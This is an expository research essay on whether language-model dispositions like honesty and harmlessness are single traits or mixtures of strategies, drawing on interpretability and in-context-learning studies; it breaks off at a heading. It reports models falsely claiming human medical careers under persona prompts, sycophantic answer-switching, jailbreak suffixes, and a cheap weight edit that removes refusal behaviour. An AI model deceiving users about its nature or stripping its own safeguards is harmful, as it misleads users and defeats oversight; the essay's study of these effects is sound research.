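# Model dispositions as mixtures of competing strategies

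## What it means to call a disposition a mixture

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers and users commonly describe these models by their dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way over a range of situations, such as telling the truth or declining harmful requests. People usually speak of each disposition as a single quantity that a test can measure and further training can raise. A rival view treats a model's honesty or harmlessness as the joint output of several strategies, each an identifiable way of turning an input into an output. On this view, the balance between strategies shifts with the input and with the model's training. An honesty score is then an average over different strategies, and it can change a lot when the balance shifts, even if the strategies themselves stay the same.

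Whether a model admits to being an AI can depend on its instructions. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen openly released models the same four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired it. With no special instructions, or with an instruction to act as an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers. When the instructions cast the same models, without any retraining, as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, the figure fell to 24.0%. One of Meta's Llama models described going to medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations.

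The models were following instructions when they played human characters, and Diep does not claim they intended to deceive. But obedience to the role doesn't explain the whole pattern, because disclosure was still 60.1% in a financial adviser role. In a separate run with the neurosurgeon role, disclosure started at 22.7%. It rose to 66.6% when the instructions also told the models to be honest if asked what they really were, but only to 26.2% with a general instruction to prioritize honesty. If honesty were a single disposition, one would expect the general instruction to have a larger effect.

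*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asked a Llama model exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again, preceded by a biography of an expert user and that user's own answer. The model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user 8.5% of the time, although no one had asked it to play a part.

None of this refutes the idea of a single trait. Dispositions concern what a thing would do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an object doesn't seem to need to behave in any particular way to have them. A glass can be fragile and never break. Many ordinary dispositions are also "multi-track", meaning that no single statement of the form "if this happens, it does that" captures them, and *Multi‐track dispositions* (2013) argues that philosophers have badly underestimated the extent of this. Psychologists have had the same debate about people. Situationists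 cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Their critics dispute the experiments, or redefine character traits to include the situation. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which recounts this debate, observes that many moral benchmarks for language models assume stable values. A defender of the single trait can redefine models' traits in the same way and call "honest unless told to be human" one trait with an unusual condition, so a mixture account has to do more than redescribe the same changes in behaviour.

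### Training, context and activations

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how text continues, using a large body of books, news articles, code and forum threads. In post-training, developers make it act as an assistant by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that training sets) to reinforce the responses they prefer in dialogues with users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting a story or a forum thread well requires some model of the people in it. A persona is a character with its own traits that a network can represent and speak as. The Assistant is the persona that post-training makes the default in conversations with users. Accounts can differ on whether Diep's neurosurgeon is a second persona or the Assistant acting a part.

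In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by the input, without any change to the parameters. A model that has read a hundred questions answered in a cynical voice will tend to answer the next one cynically. Diep's role instructions also worked through the input alone, as does the deployment context, which is the task a model is doing while it makes a choice, such as writing a news article or a forum post. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a supposedly neutral prompt with no such task drew formal, essay-like prose with more hedging than any other context in the comparison, so leaving the task out does not expose an underlying disposition.

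Researchers also study a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes text. A direction is a line in the space of these activations along which some property varies. Researchers often find one by taking the average activations over prompts that show the property and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Steering adds the direction to the activations, or removes it, to change behaviour. An activation v becomes v + m·d, where d is the direction and m sets the strength. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that it affects what the model does requires an intervention such as steering.

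### The formula

A mixture is a description of behaviour as a weighted combination of a few strategies:

p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · pₖ(y | x)

Let x be the whole input and y a possible output, so p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x. The subscript k identifies a strategy. pₖ(y | x) is the probability of y if the model used only strategy k, and wₖ(x) is that strategy's weight, or share of influence, for input x. The weights are never negative and add up to one. They may change over training, so the formula describes a model at one stage.

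The idea has precedents in work on both human values and language models. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, summarized in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains human values as influences that past rewards have formed and that particular contexts activate when a person makes decisions. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) splits a model's output into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. It proves that if the two differ enough, and the ill-behaved one starts with any weight above zero, some sufficiently long prompt brings the model's behaviour as close as one likes to the ill-behaved component. Text that is more probable under that component shifts weight towards it.

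Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) turn this into an explicit rule in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their components are concepts, such as a particular personality. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a concept c is proportional to p(c) · p(x | c), where p(c) is the concept's starting probability and p(x | c) is the probability of the input x if that concept applied. In their account, examples in the input affect p(x | c), while steering affects p(c).

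### Description, algorithm, circuit

People who call a model's behaviour a mixture may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. They may mean only that a weighted combination of strategies matches the model's outputs. They may mean that the model runs several algorithms and combines the results. Or they may mean that those algorithms have separable parts in the network, so that someone could remove one and leave the rest working. These claims correspond loosely to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language models. The levels describe what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is, what representations and processes the system uses, and how the hardware realizes them.

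The descriptive claim can be supported without examining the network's internals. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on families of simple tasks, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. They defined two ideal predictors, one that assumes the current urn is among those in the training data and one that assumes it could be any urn of the same general kind. Their theory, which has three free parameters and doesn't use the networks' own parameters, takes a weighted average of the two predictors. This average came very close to the networks' predictions, even under training conditions they had not used for fitting. The networks could therefore be computing the blend in a single procedure, without running either predictor as a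 separate step.

Showing that a model actually runs several algorithms requires examining its internal states, but even this evidence can be ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several incompatible algorithms matched the internal states perfectly under the field's standard causal test, and several different subnetworks each reproduced the behaviour without error. Richer tasks may leave fewer candidates than these toy networks did, but an algorithm that passes the standard test may still not be the only one that does.

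Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) come nearest to showing separable parts in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They studied a two-layer transformer that learns to continue random sequences and moves between four strategies depending on how varied its training data are and how long it trains. They cut the network's internal connections one at a time, replacing what each carried with its average value, and measured how much the predictions changed. Each strategy had its own sparse circuit. However, these circuits belong to different phases of training and different datasets, so they are weaker evidence of separable parts than four modules found side by side in one finished network would be.

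*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) followed a small network as it switched between two strategies, and found that they shared parts. The network began by reading labels off the examples in its input and ended by relying mostly on associations stored in its parameters. The first layer changed during the switch, but the second hardly did. Although the strategies competed, removing the second layer to get rid of one would have damaged the other. This matters for safety work because a good description of the strategies is enough to forecast a model's behaviour, but deleting a bad strategy requires parts that can be removed without damaging the rest of the model.

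### Why a good fit proves little

The descriptive claim is very easy to satisfy. Go back to the neurosurgeon and posit two strategies, one that always acknowledges being an AI and one that never does. The weight of the first must then equal the disclosure rate: 0.24 for the neurosurgeon, 0.60 for the financial adviser, nearly 1 with no role. The fit is perfect and says nothing, because it has renamed the data. (Those rates are also averages over sixteen models, whose individual averages under professional roles ran from 2.8% to 74.2%, so part of the apparent mixture is a mixture of models. Within a single model, though, the gap between the two roles still reached 55 to 69 percentage points in some cases.)

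A mixture can describe more complicated behaviour by adding components, in the worst case one for every input. *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models* (2016) proves a general version of this for statistical models that add up simple components with input-dependent weights. With enough components, such a model can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs as closely as desired.

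The claim that a disposition is a mixture has content only if it could prove false. To make that possible, the analyst must name a few strategies beforehand, state what each predicts, hold the weights fixed or tie them to a rule, and then predict cases not used to fit the weights. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did this for a small transformer in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They wrote out four algorithms and fitted four weights on sequences from sources in the training data. With the same weights, they predicted how well the network would do on sources absent from its training data, including during a period of training when its performance on them got worse.

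Honesty is a much harder case because the strategies are hard to write out precisely. "Stay in the role" does not specify what a model playing a neurosurgeon should answer when a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine. Until someone specifies that, the formula makes no prediction about the answer, and its weights can be adjusted to fit whatever the model does.

### The same average, different conversations

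A mixture that does meet these restrictions differs from a single propensity in ways that the average rate of misbehavior doesn't show. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model picks one strategy at the start of each conversation and uses it for all ten questions. One strategy, with weight 0.1, misbehaves on every question, and the others never misbehave. Then 90% of conversations are clean, and the other 10% are bad throughout. If the model instead has a single propensity to misbehave, with an independent 10% chance at each question, the probability that all ten answers are clean is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

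| | Strategy held for the whole conversation | Independent 10% chance per question |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers overall | 10% | 10% |
| Clean conversations | 90% | about 35% |
| Conversations with ten bad answers | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance of a bad second answer after a bad first one | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of a bad second answer after a clean first one | 0% | 10% |

A tester who asks one question per conversation cannot distinguish a held strategy from an independent propensity, because both give 10%. The difference appears in the formula only when y stands for the whole transcript. For a held strategy, we multiply the probabilities of the ten answers within each strategy and then take the weighted sum, while for an independent propensity, we take the weighted sum at each question and then multiply the results.

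Bad answers can come in clumps even when the disposition is not a mixture. Earlier answers remain in the input, so a model that has described its residency in one reply may continue the story in the next. For this reason, Diep, who asked four questions in a fixed order within one conversation, did not count the four answers as independent observations. A single propensity that is stronger in some conversations than in others would also produce clumps. An experimenter could distinguish some of these explanations by replacing the model's earlier bad answers with honest ones and checking whether the later answers stay bad.

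There are four main positions on what lies behind a measured value. The one-trait position, which *EigenBench* (2025) puts forward as a hypothesis, is that models have measurable tendencies that persist across prompts. Park and colleagues argue that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms whose balance depends on the context and the training, and the competing-strategies position extends this argument to values. Marks and colleagues set out a third position, that models select among characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one persona whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes the fourth position, that the profiles tests assign to models come mostly from the tests.

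## The case that a value is one trait

Defenders of the one-trait position claim that one underlying quantity accounts for much of what a model does across situations, even if its behaviour varies between them. If they are right, a tester who measures honesty in a few situations learns something about the rest. Two kinds of evidence support this view. Models' choices are far more consistent with one another than a collection of unrelated habits would be, and researchers have found single directions in a network's activations that control a whole class of behaviour.

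### Choices that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and the models had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes, which gave them a probability that the model prefers one to the other. The list makes 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones, mainly pairs that looked close in value and contained outcomes with few comparisons so far.

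They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. In their model the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome a over outcome b is

P(a over b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two means are equal, the model chooses a half the time. If a's mean is higher by exactly the amount in the denominator, it chooses a about 84% of the time.

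No set of utilities can fit a model that prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If a model chose by tossing a coin, one triple in four would form such a cycle. In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The larger the model, the better its fitted utilities also predicted choices outside the fitting data. The researchers then asked questions with free-text answers, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The free-text result is the most useful for the one-trait view, because it shows a loose link between choices in one format and behaviour in another.

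The ranking also stayed similar when the prompts changed. The researchers repeated the measurement on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions, with labels other than "A" and "B", and after unrelated software-engineering text. Utilities from one version correlated strongly with utilities from the others.

These checks leave out the changes most likely to shift the balance between strategies. A model would pass all of them if one strategy held nearly all the weight throughout the test. In another test, the researchers told a model to be a particular politician before it chose. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. So one network can produce very different rankings on instruction, and the ranking it gives without a role may belong to the Assistant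 alone. The checks also kept the forced-choice format, while later researchers have retested such preferences with the task changed.

The data also contain a second strategy. When their preferences were weak, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed there, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference in a format that has no option for it. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns "always A" into 50–50, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices better after this correction. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure a preference, but it also removes from the data a habit that competes with the preference and has more influence as the preference weakens.

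Fitted utilities can conflict with what a model reports about itself. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny preferring either population when asked directly. On the one-trait view, the many comparisons reveal a value that the denial hides. But one could equally say that a direct question about equality and a long series of forced choices draw on different strategies, and the utilities can't show which description is right.

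### One direction for refusal

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. In large models, the probes were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already gone further with one disposition, declining harmful requests. They intervened on the activations of 13 openly released chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

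For each model, they took the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at several positions just after the instruction, then kept the single direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. To remove it, they replaced each activation v with

v − (v·d)d

where d is the direction scaled to length one. This deletes the part of v that lies along d and leaves the rest alone. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and after the deletion they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction had the opposite effect and made models refuse harmless requests. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

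Editing the parameters makes the same deletion permanent, and doing so cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edit hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so it was not simply breaking the models. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, dropped consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse.

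A smaller experiment on a single model may matter more for the one-trait view. Some strings of apparent nonsense get a model to comply with a harmful request when they are added to the end of it. When the researchers added one of these strings to harmful requests to a small Qwen model, made by Alibaba, the activation along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of a harmless request. A random string of the same length left it high. The context changed the behaviour by moving the model along the direction the researchers had found by other means, which is how a single trait should respond to a situation.

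The edit worked better in some contexts than in others. On a standard set of 159 harmful tasks, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 carried out 62.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 4.4% with its default one. An edited 7-billion-parameter Qwen model carried out 74.8% without its system prompt and 79.2% with it. Something other than the deleted direction apparently still kept Llama 2 from complying when its system prompt was present.

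Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger". If so, it would carry the model's assessment of the request rather than the disposition to refuse, which acts on that assessment. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), has found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

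### Persona vectors

Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, which may make them unusually easy to control. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, takes many more forms. Runjin Chen and colleagues extended the method to such traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen's team found one vector each for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used these vectors to predict and control the personality changes that follow training on narrow data. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that developers can also anticipate such changes by comparing training data with a vector.

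Despite its name, a persona vector represents one trait, not a whole character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers build one. They start from a description of the trait and write some prompts that bring it out and others that suppress it, and the model answers both kinds. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep the answers that pass on both scores, and the persona vector is the difference in average activations between the two groups of answers.

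Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these vectors form by extracting them from 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B, which are copies saved at different points in pretraining. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final vector for the same trait, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This is a substantial resemblance, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. In a replication on another open model, Apertus 8B, early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant, while those for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

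If a single direction controls each trait, a vector extracted from one kind of text should also work in others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogue and narration, then tested each vector on all three. The table shows how many points each vector added to the average evil score, which was 1.6 out of 100 without steering.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
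|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Eight of the nine effects were statistically significant, all except the dialogue vector's effect on narration. The narration vector even worked better on dialogue than the dialogue vector did. The size of the effect depended much more on the text being steered than on the source of the vector, as one would expect if all three vectors act on the same trait and some settings allow that trait to show more than others.

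*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) makes it less clear that sycophancy is one trait. It steered models with vectors for general critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made for that purpose in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although the role vectors had low cosine similarity with the purpose-made one. The paper cautions that a difference in direction does not establish a difference in mechanism. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the sycophancy direction still moves the activations along that direction by a fifth of the vector's length, so a large enough multiplier can make it move them as far as the sycophancy vector does. One test would be to delete the sycophancy direction and see whether the skeptic vector still reduces sycophancy.

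### The reply from human psychology

A coherent ranking and a controllable direction don't explain why the neurosurgeon role made Diep's models so much less likely to admit to being AI. Psychologists had the same difficulty explaining people's behaviour. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’* describes an early study of honesty in 8,000 schoolchildren, which found extremely low correlations between a child's behaviour in different situations. Children who readily inflated their own test scores did not reliably cheat on a puzzle.

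In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research in which the correlation between a trait and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4. He concluded that the idea of broad traits was untenable, except possibly for intelligence.

Trait psychologists had two good answers. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted well-known effects of situations to correlations and found that they were no larger than those for traits. Even in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority told people to give what they believed were electric shocks, the situation's correlation with behaviour was about 0.4. Seymour Epstein pointed out that behaviour is much more consistent when averaged over many occasions. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, then averages over two separate sets of n situations correlate at nr / (1 + (n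 − 1)r). With r = 0.3 and n = 20, that comes to 0.90. A trait can therefore predict someone's long-run average behaviour very well even if it is nearly useless for predicting a single act.

William Fleeson's whole trait theory treats variation in behavior as part of the trait. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) describes a trait as the distribution of a person's states, where a state is how honest or outgoing the person is over a short period, such as a few minutes or hours. Two people might both be moderately outgoing on average, though one is nearly always moderately outgoing and the other alternates between silence and high spirits. Fleeson had people report their states repeatedly in daily life. According to the summary in *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, he found that both the average and the spread were stable characteristics of a person. An outgoing person can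 therefore be quiet at a funeral without contradicting the theory. A counterexample would be a distribution that changed unpredictably from one month to the next.

This reply defends only some kinds of trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) distinguishes stability, behaving the same way in repeated situations of one kind, from consistency, behaving the same way across very different kinds of situation. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, who revived Mischel's challenge, accepted that people have stable traits for narrow situations but denied that most people have broad, consistent ones. A developer can use a model's honesty in testing to predict its honesty in a new job only if that honesty is consistent.

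Whole trait theory also has an explanatory half, in which Fleeson and Jayawickreme attribute states to social-cognitive mechanisms, including a person's goals and beliefs. Many such mechanisms may produce one trait. The theory therefore supports describing honesty as one quantity, but it gives no reason to expect that a single mechanism produces it. People's averages are also stable partly because their lives are stable. A language model can move from homework help to debt collection in an afternoon, which changes its mix of situations and therefore its average, even if its behaviour in each situation stays the same.

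### What the view predicts

A simple formula, of a kind that test designers use for exam questions, makes the one-trait view testable:

P(i, s) = F(tᵢ − hₛ)

P(i, s) is the probability that model i behaves honestly in situation s. The model's level of honesty is tᵢ, the pressure against honesty in the situation is hₛ, and F is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The neurosurgeon role would have a high hₛ. The formula allows a model's honesty to vary widely between situations, but the model has the same tᵢ in all of them.

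A model with a higher t is therefore more honest in every situation, so models should rank in the same order everywhere, apart from sampling error. The one-trait view predicts that the Diep models that most often admitted to being AI when playing a neurosurgeon also did so most often when playing a financial adviser. A reversal that persisted under repeated sampling would count against this view. But a stable order would not refute the mixture view, because the weights of two strategies could depend on the same t and h and produce identical rates.

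Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, ran a rough version of this test. They instructed language-model agents to be high or low in a personality trait and put them in four kinds of conversation, including a dispute over a refund and a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire. When another language model rated the transcripts, agents told to be high in a trait consistently scored higher on it. The agents' behavior was less consistent. Those told to be extraverted reached agreement about the artworks in 80% of cases, compared with 40% for introverts, but they settled the refund dispute in only 10% of cases, compared with 20% for introverts. The difference in the refund dispute is small, and agreement is only an indirect sign of extraversion. Han and colleagues interpret the variation as the kind of adaptation to context that whole trait theory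 describes. The personalities also came from instructions, so a model's own dispositions may not behave the same way.

The second prediction is that each value has one internal direction that controls it. A direction that researchers extract in one situation should track and steer the value in all the others, and after they delete it, no other direction should be able to restore control. Finding one direction that controlled honesty about the model's own identity but not about facts, and another that did the reverse, would be strong evidence against the view.

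If a value is one trait, training should change t and so shift behaviour in the same direction in every situation. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on unseen comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This fits the prediction, but the comparisons all had the same format, and agreement was measured only before and after training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed training more closely and found that persona vectors turned gradually towards their final direction over pretraining, with the largest movements early on. In post-training, by contrast, traits were suppressed mostly at one stage, when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

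If honesty is one trait, then as t rises, honesty should improve first in the situations with the least pressure against it and last in those with the most, in the same order for every model. Training that made a model more honest in some situations and less honest in others would contradict the formula, even if the change were gradual. A sudden jump in honest behaviour would not by itself refute the view, because F can be steep, and a small rise in t can then carry a model past a threshold.

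## The case for competing strategies, from small models of in-context learning

A sudden change in behaviour could mean that one quantity has crossed a threshold, or that one strategy has replaced another. To distinguish these, researchers need to know what each strategy would do, and nobody has specified that for honesty. The best evidence for competing strategies therefore comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers create the data and can write each plausible strategy as a formula. These networks have nothing resembling values, but they show how strategies can compete and what evidence is needed to demonstrate that they do.

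### Learning to continue a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B. After an A, it produces another A with probability 0.9 and a B with probability 0.1. After a B, it produces an A with probability 0.3 and another B with probability 0.7. These four probabilities make up the chain's transition matrix and determine how often each state occurs in the long run, which here is 75% for A and 25% for B.

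Park and colleagues used chains with ten states and drew each chain's 100 transition probabilities at random. They made sets of 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 2,048 chains, and trained a separate two-layer transformer on each set. At each training step, they picked chains from the set, generated fresh sequences of 512 states, and trained the network to predict each next state from the ones before it. Nothing in the input identified the chain. The network almost never saw the same sequence twice, so it could memorize the chains but not the sequences.

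They tested each network on sequences from the chains in its training set (familiar chains) and from freshly drawn ones (new chains). They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the chain's true ones and grows as the two differ more. A network can do well on a new chain only through in-context learning, by working out from the input how the chain behaves.

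### Four ways to predict the next state

Park and colleagues described four algorithms that a network might use for this task. An algorithm can look only at how often each state occurs in the input, or at how often each state follows each other state. (Each state is one token, the unit of text a language model processes, so these are single-token and token-pair statistics.) It can then predict directly from these statistics (inference), or use them to find the training chains that best fit the input and predict from those chains' transition matrices (retrieval).

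Suppose the input has t states and ends in state i. The inference algorithms give the next state j these probabilities:

single-token inference: P(j) = (times j has occurred) / t

pair inference: P(j) = (1 + times j has followed i) / (k + times any state has followed i)

Here k is the number of states. The added 1 and k keep the algorithm from ruling out a transition merely because it hasn't happened yet. The retrieval algorithms both take an average over the training chains:

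P(j) = Σₙ sₙ · Tₙ(i, j)

Tₙ(i, j) is chain n's probability of moving from i to j, and sₙ is that chain's share of the average. A chain's share is larger the better it fits the input and the more often it comes up in training. Single-token retrieval measures fit by multiplying the chain's long-run frequencies for every state in the input. Pair retrieval instead multiplies the chain's probabilities for every transition in the input.

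A small example shows how much these algorithms' predictions can differ. Suppose the training set is split equally between the two-state chain above and an alternating chain, which switches state with probability 0.9. The input is AABAABAABA, which comes from neither chain.

| Algorithm | What it finds in the input | Probability that the next state is A |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token inference | 7 of the 10 states are A | 0.70 |
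| Pair inference | A has followed A in 3 of 6 cases | 0.50 |
| Single-token retrieval | The counts favour the first chain, 68% to 32% | 0.64 |
| Pair retrieval | The transitions favour the alternating chain, 96% to 4% | 0.13 |

Pair retrieval is the best possible method on familiar chains. It only has to identify one chain from a known list, which takes a much shorter sequence than estimating all the transition probabilities from scratch. On a new chain, it can assign high probability to wrong predictions, as it may here. Pair inference needs a longer sequence but works equally well on familiar and new chains, so it is the general solution to the task.

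### Telling the algorithms apart

To find out whether a network used pairs of consecutive states, Park and colleagues shuffled the states in its input, which keeps the count of each state but destroys the information in the transitions. If the network's predictions got much worse, it had been relying on pairs.

To distinguish retrieval from inference, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and worked out the transition matrix that its predictions implied. They compared this matrix with the nearest chain in the training set and with the nearest chain in an equally large set of random chains that the network had never seen:

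proximity to retrieval = 1 − (distance to nearest training chain) / (distance to nearest random chain)

A network that uses only its input is not expected to land closer to the training chains, so its score should be near 0. A network that reproduces a training chain exactly scores 1.

The two tests divided the training conditions into four regions, which Park and colleagues call algorithmic phases. In each region, one algorithm accounts for most of the network's behaviour. Comparing the network directly with each algorithm's predictions confirmed this division. Early in training, networks mostly used single-token inference. With 4 training chains, they then moved to single-token retrieval and later to pair retrieval. With 2,048 chains, they went straight to pair inference and showed no noticeable sign of retrieval by the end of training, at about 108,000 steps.

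### How a network loses the general solution

The network with 64 training chains switched from single-token to pair inference after roughly 600 steps, and its error dropped sharply on both familiar and new chains. From about 1,000 steps on, its error kept falling slowly on familiar chains but rose again on new ones, as pair retrieval gradually took over. Training rewards good predictions only on the training chains, where retrieval does better, so nothing in the process preserved pair inference, which also works on new chains.

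A simpler demonstration used the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, which is extremely unlikely to come from a random chain. When pair inference dominated, the network continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After more training, accuracy fell to one third because the network now followed the training chain with the most similar transitions.

Over tens of thousands of steps, the same network's error fell steadily on familiar chains and rose on new ones. If in-context learning were a single ability that a network has more or less of, both errors should have moved in the same direction. One could define the ability as skill on new chains alone, but the improvement on familiar chains would then need a separate explanation.

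Late in training, in a network with 16 training chains, the error on new chains first rose as the input got longer and then fell. Park and colleagues attribute the rise to retrieval. When the input is short, retrieval averages over many training chains and makes a tolerable prediction. When the input is longer, retrieval settles on the nearest training chain, and when chains have ten states, that chain is usually further from the new chain than the average of all the training chains is. They attribute the later fall to a shift towards single-token inference.

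### Weights that predict behaviour on new chains

The phases show which algorithm dominates, but not whether the others still contribute. To measure that, Park and colleagues looked for the weights w that minimize the average of

(p_network − Σₐ wₐ · pₐ)²

over sequences from familiar chains, where pₐ is the prediction of algorithm a. The remaining error was around 0.001 in most conditions, on a scale where probabilities run from 0 to 1. It reached about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases, so a simple weighted sum works slightly less well while one algorithm is replacing another.

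The fit is flexible because it uses a new set of weights for each checkpoint and number of chains, so Park and colleagues checked it by fitting four arbitrary rules, such as always predicting state 0. The weights on these rules stayed largely constant during training and showed no phases. When the rules were fitted together with the real algorithms, they received weights near zero.

Predicting error on new chains is a harder test. At each checkpoint, Park and colleagues ran the four algorithms on sequences from new chains and combined their answers using the weights from familiar chains. For the 64-chain network, the combined answers reproduced the sharp drop in error and the slow rise that followed. They repeated the test on a 128-chain network that encoded the positions of its inputs differently. Its error on familiar chains declined smoothly, but the weights showed that several algorithms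 had replaced one another, and they predicted the abrupt changes in its error on new chains.

This is the experiment's strongest result for the mixture view, because familiar data alone revealed a change that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. However, the networks always did slightly better on new chains than the weights predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that pair inference may remain in the network alongside pair retrieval, and that some circuit turns on retrieval mainly for familiar sequences. If so, the weights depend on the input, and weights from familiar data overstate how much the network uses retrieval on unfamiliar data.

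### Evidence from inside the networks

A close fit to the outputs doesn't show that a network runs these algorithms. Park and colleagues looked for memorized chains in the network's second layer by measuring how closely individual neurons' outputs matched rows of a transition matrix. With 4 training chains, the average distance was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for unseen ones. The gap shrank to 0.11 against 0.13 with 64 chains, and nearly vanished with 2,048, at 0.17 against 0.18. We would expect this if retrieval stores the chains and inference doesn't, but the 64-chain gap is small and the evidence is only correlational.

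Gibson and colleagues later intervened on networks trained for the same task. When a network uses pair retrieval, its second layer averages information about transitions over the whole sequence into one summary. They inserted the summary from a sequence produced by chain B while the network was reading one from chain A, and the network then made predictions according to B's transition matrix. So during pair retrieval, the network identifies a chain and looks up its transition probabilities. During pair inference, the second layer instead finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads which states followed them.

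These results do more than describe the behavior of networks well inside a phase, but they are less informative about the boundaries. Near a boundary, the patterns of attention (which earlier positions the network draws on) look like a blend of the patterns on either side, as we would expect from a mixture. But nobody has shown that the pair inference circuit remains intact once retrieval has taken over. Park and colleagues leave this question open. It matters because a strategy that is dormant rather than lost could return without having to form again.

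### Trading loss against complexity

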